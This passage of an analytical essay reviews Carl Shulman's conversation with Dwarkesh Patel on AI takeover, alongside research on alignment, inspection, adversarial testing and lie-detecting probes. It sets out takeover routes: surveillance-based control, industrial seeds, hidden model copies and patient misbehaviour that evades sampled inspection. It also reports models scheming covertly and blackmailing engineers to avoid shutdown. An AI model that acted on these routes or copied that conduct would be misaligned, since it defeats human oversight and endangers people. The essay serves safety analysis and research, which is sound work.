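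Kokotajlo's lesson for AI is that people should picture a war between humans and other humans with AI advisers, in which the advisers end up in charge. Shulman similarly thought that human factions, each pursuing its own interests, might do much of the subjugating of humanity.

Historians have made the Spanish achievement look less remarkable. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Matthew Restall stresses that native and black allies vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. An Oxford University Press blog post on the fall of the Aztec capital traces the idea of an extraordinary conquest back to Spanish propaganda.

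Disease is the bigger problem for the analogy. A SuperSummary study guide lists epidemic disease first among the five factors that Restall thinks explain the outcome. According to HistoryNet's review of a later book of his, Restall credits Cortés's victories to other captains, smallpox and thousands of native allies, and portrays Cortés as in control of nothing. The Inca empire was suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived.

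After readers raised this, Kokotajlo limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew that limit after reading three long history books, and in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed. His best evidence is a third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal without help from plague or civil war. But in the essay, Kokotajlo overstates this success by writing that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513. Afonso failed to take Aden that year, which left the entrance to the Red Sea open to his rivals. He also wanted only ports, and had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro.

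The history therefore supports Shulman's claim about allies well. The more local people contributed to the conquest, the clearer it is that a newcomer can win by joining an existing conflict. The history gives much weaker support to the idea that a small force can win through cleverness alone. In Shulman's scenario an AI might cause its own epidemic, which would make the case more like Mexico, but the analogy would then depend on the biological threat and would no longer be separate evidence. The Spaniards also depended less on their enemies than AIs would. When the Aztecs besieged them in the capital in 1520, the Spaniards fought their way out and found shelter with allies, but AIs would still need the electricity that people supply.

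### Could people fight back afterwards?

Patel said that the Taliban and the Vietcong had defeated the United States with old weapons. Vietnam is a less clear example than he suggested, because North Vietnam had modern Soviet air defences, and its regular army, rather than the Vietcong, captured Saigon with tanks in 1975, two years after American combat forces had left.

Shulman replied that in both wars the Americans could destroy any fixed position but, within the legal and moral limits they accepted, could not stop local people from attacking them. He thought AI would be extremely good at preventing such attacks because it could watch and listen to everyone through the cameras and microphones in billions of smartphones. He mentioned a scenario from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* in which people have to wear devices that can kill them by remote control. Satellites and other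 sensors could find anyone without one. He concluded that any successful resistance would have to come much earlier.

That answers the objection for an AI that already rules a territory. Until there are robots, though, an AI that can watch people still needs humans to arrest them. An early takeover would depend on the police and soldiers of governments that had surrendered or made a deal, and those people could refuse orders or change sides.

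### Surviving mutual destruction

Nuclear deterrence works because each side wants to survive. Shulman thought that desire might restrain AIs much less than people. Training creates and destroys copies of a model all the time, so it may produce goals that give little weight to any one copy's survival. Such an AI might need only some copies to survive somewhere and be able to rebuild. Patel compared this to worker ants, which readily die for their queen because she passes on their genes.

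Rivalry among AIs might still restrain them. Shulman compared them to lions with neighbouring territories. A lion that fights one rival may die, and even if it wins, most of the benefit goes to lions that stayed out of the fight. AI factions that could not cooperate would have similar reasons to avoid a war.

The argument also requires that the surviving copies have some industry to rebuild with. Shulman imagined a compact "seed" of industry in a remote place, perhaps built around future versions of 3D printers. It would have to make new parts faster than the old ones wore out, but it would not have to match today's factories. An AI with a few such seeds could destroy everything else and start again.

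No such industry exists. Just making advanced chips takes a worldwide network of specialised suppliers, and Shulman accepted that a seed would have to be either very large or built with technology nobody has yet. The ability to carry on without people is also the fourth of RAND's requirements for an AI. Until an AI has that ability, killing most of humanity would also stop the power stations and repairs that keep it running. An AI about to lose its servers might carry out the threat anyway, but one that still had a chance of winning would have a strong reason not to.

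### Where would the AIs run?

Shulman conceded that once the AIs revealed themselves, governments could find and destroy the large server farms they ran on. His 80-terabyte model would also be hard to move somewhere less obvious, because it would need about 1,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

The need for so many chips is a weaker limit than it sounds, because a thousand would fit in an ordinary data centre and newer chips have more memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, introduced in 2025, has 288 gigabytes, so about 280 would be enough. Shulman added that a model built only to steer military equipment could be smaller, because it needs less knowledge of the rest of the world than a general model does.

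A few hidden copies of the AI would be far less powerful than the huge number that could run on the big server farms. To keep its main advantage, the AI would have to protect those farms from governments that knew where they were, or persuade a friendly state to build new ones. Construction would take many months and a great deal of electricity, and rival governments could watch it from space.

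## Why Shulman expected alignment to succeed more often than not

Patel was surprised that Shulman, who could describe a takeover in such detail, did not think one was more likely. Shulman told him that humanity has two chances to avoid it. Fairly ordinary safety work may be enough to keep early AI systems from ever acquiring hostile motives. If they do acquire them, people who still have hard power may be able to get those AIs to do the remaining alignment research before the AIs can break free. He called this a second saving throw, after the dice roll that lets a player in a role-playing game escape harm.

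Shulman split his 75 to 80% chance of avoiding takeover roughly equally between advance work and the late rescue. If the total is 75% and the shares are exactly equal, advance work succeeds in 37.5% of cases, and the rescue must succeed in 60% of the rest. Shulman did not give these figures himself, but this reconstruction shows how much his estimate depends on the rescue. If the rescue succeeded in only 30% of those cases, the chance of takeover would rise from 25% to about 44%.

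### What motives training might produce

Pessimists often compare training with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who use contraception. Shulman accepted that evolution often fails like this, but he told Patel that human learning gives some reason for hope. In the long run, the brain's reward system would favour direct stimulation by a drug or a machine. Many people reject this because they have learned to care about their children, rather than about the feeling that their children are well.

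In the same way, an AI's motives depend on the training it has had so far, not on where endless training would lead. An AI that learned to be honest might stay honest even when it could seize control of its own reward. Early systems also know less about their own situation, and an AI that can't reliably tell when it would be caught will find it hard to limit its honesty to times when someone is checking.

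Shulman would count alignment as a success if AIs resembled a sober, ethical person committed to not seizing power, even if they were not perfect. Such AIs could examine each small change to their successors before adopting it themselves.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, is more optimistic. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, he argues that we can learn almost nothing about AI training from evolution. Evolution shaped the genome, which only sets up how a brain learns, whereas gradient descent works directly on an AI's values and thinking. People like ice cream because eating it rewards them, so he concludes that developers should avoid rewarding bad actions.

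Pope was answering Yudkowsky, not Shulman, and his advice is harder to follow than it sounds. Raters who get the Monty Hall problem wrong unknowingly reward a false answer, and Pope himself says that developers often don't know exactly what their systems reward.

### Why inspection is not like policing

Shulman thought people could control a huge number of AIs by inspecting a small sample of their work. When developers train on the outputs they inspect, gradient descent alters the weights that every copy of the next model will use. By contrast, a police force that caught only one crime in a million would not deter the other criminals.

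Suppose 0.1% of an AI's outputs contain misbehaviour that inspectors would recognise. The chance that 1,000 random samples include at least one such output is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 10,000 samples, it is more than 99.99%. Inspectors who sample outputs at random will therefore soon catch an AI that cheats habitually.

Inspecting samples of output removes careless AIs but will probably miss a patient one that waits for a single real opportunity. If an AI misbehaves in one output in a billion, 1,000 samples have only a one in a million chance of including that output. Shulman admitted that it is very difficult to distinguish an honest AI from one that lies only after many checks have convinced it that lying is safe.

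### Staging the opportunity

Developers can try to catch a patient AI with adversarial examples, which are test situations built to draw out bad behaviour, such as a chance to cheat that looks unsupervised. The AI's best defence is to look for signs that the situation is fake.

Shulman suggested using a technique called relaxed adversarial training to test how an AI would act if it believed it had a real opportunity to misbehave. Researchers ask the AI whether a copy of it would ever lie or plant a backdoor, and how the copy would know the opportunity was real. The AI might reply that the copy would check whether certain data were consistent. Researchers then look for the pattern inside the network that represents passing this check, activate it artificially, and see whether the copy misbehaves. If this makes the copy believe the opportunity is real, they don't have to build a convincing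 fake world.

A disloyal AI would have to help with this because developers would reward it for proposing experiments that expose bad behaviour, and they could see whether the experiments worked. Shulman said that human conspirators have never had to hand over evidence against themselves to get the highest ratings. He thought AIs might deliberately do this work badly, but considered that relatively unlikely.

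Patel objected that communist spies in the Manhattan Project did good scientific work while passing on its secrets. Shulman replied that the spies were not there to sabotage the project, and that nobody was rewiring their brains each time they helped it a little more or a little less. Training does rewire an AI in this way, which is the important difference, but it acts only on behaviour that the tests bring out. An AI that does excellent work and recognises every test would be much like the spies.

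Patel also thought that any AI clever enough to do brilliant research could easily plan a power grab. Shulman agreed that understanding how to seize power would be easy, since the chatbots of 2023 could already discuss it, but he thought never letting the motive show would be much harder. A liar has to keep inventing thoughts that fit the story, while an honest person only has to remember what happened. He suspected that people evolved real moral feelings partly because the easiest way to seem trustworthy was to be fairly trustworthy.

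### What training has achieved since

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, tried to remove scheming from two OpenAI models by training them to reason about written rules against secretly breaking instructions. The rate of covert misbehaviour fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models also became more likely to mention that they were being tested, and they behaved better when they thought they were. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising tests, the weakness Shulman wanted relaxed adversarial training to overcome.

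In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied whether good behaviour carries over to situations not used in training. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but this cut its misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

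Conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked just as well with one twenty-eighth as much text, and produced the best results on a broader audit. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test. It almost never blackmailed anyone there, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. So an adversarial example can stop being a useful warning once developers have trained on it.

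The team concluded that the original misbehaviour came mainly from gaps in safety training, nearly all of which had used ordinary chats. When Claude could act on its own, it therefore treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

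This supports Shulman's hope that early systems will not be hostile, because a bad habit picked up from fiction is easier to fix than a hidden plan. It is weaker evidence about an AI that is deliberately waiting to act. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment training adopted different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they were trained on beforehand. Developers can evidently shape a model's motives, but they can't infer those motives from its alignment training alone.

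### Detecting lies from the inside

A working neural lie detector would make it much harder for an AI to wait. Shulman was fairly optimistic about building one, because ordinary training does not optimize a network's internals to be hard to read. Patel pointed out that one neuron can take part in representing many things. Shulman agreed that nobody would find a single neuron for deception, but he thought that experiments could still show which detectors work.

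Shulman proposed training an AI to argue for claims whose truth researchers can check, such as that a company will succeed or that a program has no backdoor, and rewarding it for fooling its audience. This would give researchers many skilled lies for testing detectors. As an early example of progress, Shulman cited work by Collin Burns and colleagues, who found patterns inside language models that track whether a statement is true. They needed no human labels because they searched for patterns that gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation.

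Patel asked whether punishing an AI whenever a detector caught it lying would just make it a better liar, as might happen with a person attached to a polygraph. Shulman replied that polygraphs measure physical signs that people can learn to control. He also wanted researchers to test this by training an AI to claim that the sky is green and seeing whether it eventually beat the detector. If it did, people would know not to rely on that detector. Patel's worry was justified. In 2025, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a safety research group, found that training against a lie detector can produce either honesty or evasion.

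Detectors have nevertheless improved quickly. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, on 163,016 conversations. Half of these contained a statement the model should have known was false. The researchers then tested the probes on AI agents they had told to carry out a hidden task alongside their normal work.

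In 14 simulated settings, the best probe had a 98.7% chance of giving a harmful step a higher score than an innocent one, compared with 50% for guessing. The strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions reached 97.7% and cost far more to run.

Another of their tests is closer to what Shulman had in mind. Two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, and only one was lying. Their words didn't reveal which, but the probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. An earlier team had found probes ineffective in this kind of test.

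These results are impressive, but lies may be much rarer in real use than in the tests. With the same error rates, a million denials that included ten lies would produce about nine correct alarms and 30,000 false ones. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes earlier probes that often mistook fiction and role-play for deception. The new probes look only for statements a model believes to be false, so they could miss a plan that relied on misleading truths. They did catch some publicly available models lying about politically sensitive topics under pressure. But researchers had deliberately given the liar in the hidden-goal test its goal, and an AI that had learned over a long period to hide from its developers might be harder to detect.

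### Firm prohibitions

Shulman thought an AI could be useful without sharing all of its developers' goals. In what he and Patel called partial alignment, an AI might prefer a different future from the one people want but still have a strong aversion to lying. Rules such as not lying are easier to train than goals for the world, because trainers can see fairly quickly whether an AI lied, but it may take years to learn whether a policy made society better.

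A takeover usually requires deception early on, so an AI that refuses to lie has fewer plans available. It might hope to retrain itself to be willing to lie, but it would have to reach that point without lying.

Patel compared this to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and to wishes that a genie grants too literally. Shulman thought Asimov's laws were terrible and conceded that developers would have to keep closing loopholes. But the prohibitions only have to hold for a while. Each one that holds lets people get more alignment work out of the AI before it can defeat their safeguards.

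Patel suggested that inner prohibitions also explain why very clever people don't seize power. Shulman thought this was only part of the reason. Any one person is vastly outnumbered and cannot make a million copies of himself, and even a dictator needs a large group of supporters. AIs could copy themselves and might one day staff the armies. Preventing an AI takeover would therefore depend much more on inner prohibitions than preventing a human one does, which is a good reason to treat partial alignment as a way to gain time and not as a permanent solution.

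### Getting research from AIs nobody trusts

If the early AIs turn out to be hostile, Shulman's plan is to get useful work from them anyway. While people control the servers, the AIs must produce good work wherever someone can check it, even if the task is to design defences against an AI revolt. People would check the results and try to stop the AIs from conspiring. He called this period "genuinely terrifying" and expected it to last a few months, or longer if people could slow things down.

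Shulman's example of a result that anyone can check was a blue banana appearing on a computer screen. Researchers would let an AI use the keyboard of a computer with no outside connection and reward it for taking over the machine and displaying the banana. If the banana appeared, they would know the safeguards had failed, even if they couldn't work out how. They could then improve the safeguards and test them again against an AI trying its hardest to defeat them.

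Patel asked how people could judge research too advanced for them to have done themselves. Shulman replied that much of the missing work is not advanced. In 2023 he thought perhaps a few hundred people were working to prevent an AI catastrophe, while tens of thousands were making AI more capable. If governments required half or even 90% of AI effort to go into safety, he said, automated researchers could do a great deal of work that people would understand. He added that people can confirm many more things than they can discover.

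He also wanted to use many smaller models, each working separately on part of a problem. A smaller model would be less able to write something like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, alongside its assigned work. Patel asked whether any number of people with an IQ of 110 could have come up with general relativity. Shulman accepted that weaker models would be slower and that ability matters a great deal in science, but he saw no sharp cut-off. He thought machine learning relies more on experiments and engineering than theoretical physics does.

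That answer is reasonable for lie detectors, which researchers can test and improve step by step. It is less convincing as a response to Yudkowsky's worry that a method that works on today's AI may not work on a much more powerful one. An AI could propose a method and correctly predict every test result while it was too weak to do harm. The method could then fail after developers made the AI more powerful, when nobody could correct it. Yudkowsky also notes that people have struggled for years to decide whether he or Paul Christiano is right about alignment, although both are honest. Judging the work of an AI that might be lying would be harder.

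Shulman thought people could settle many of the smaller questions by experiment. But he acknowledged that some failures would be irreversible, so researchers would have to experiment in safer settings and try to generalize from the results. Those experiments can't show in advance that a method will work on an AI able to take over.

### How well AIs do alignment research

AIs can now do some of this work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten problems in small open models, including deception and a tendency to agree with whatever users believe. The agents proposed training methods, tried them and used test scores to improve them. Their best methods reduced all ten problems on tests the agents had not seen, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

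The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems they tackled. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the humans closed 20%. The comparison is tilted towards the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human $150, which supports Shulman's point about how much more work automation could make possible.

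An earlier project was closer to Patel's question about supervising something smarter than oneself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that the agents closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on the correct answers after 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000.

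The agents in both projects had a score to improve. AIs do much worse when they have to judge which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Another human researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

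The human results partly support Yudkowsky. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals and judgements they were unsure of were left out. The 77% applies only to pairs whose scores were far apart. If success depends on people choosing the right research, they may often disagree about which research that is.

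*Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using AI researchers to test and improve the methods for evaluating AI work, including ways to detect scheming. This would use them for the work they do best. But in the rescue Shulman describes, the AIs want the research to fail, and neither of Anthropic's projects was designed to test agents with that motive.

### People's own weaknesses

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes about philosophy, raised a different problem in an online exchange with Shulman. Training rewards AIs for whatever human judges approve of, and people have weaknesses besides being easy to deceive. They become addicted, believe absurd conspiracy theories, and reject obvious truths when accepting them would lower their status. Dai feared that lie detectors and adversarial training would mostly replace an obvious disaster with a less obvious one, in which people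 lose their judgement or settle on the wrong values.

Shulman replied that aligned AI could make science and prediction markets much better at correcting their mistakes. It could, with little effort, check arguments for consistency, cross-examine them and test them against forecasts, on every subject including philosophy. He expected this to bring people's views much closer together. Dai was not persuaded, because people understand much better how science makes progress than how philosophy does, and the same methods may not work for both.

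Dai's objection does not reduce Shulman's 75% chance of avoiding a takeover, since a society that goes wrong while its AIs remain loyal has not been taken over. It does mean that a good future is less likely than avoiding a takeover.
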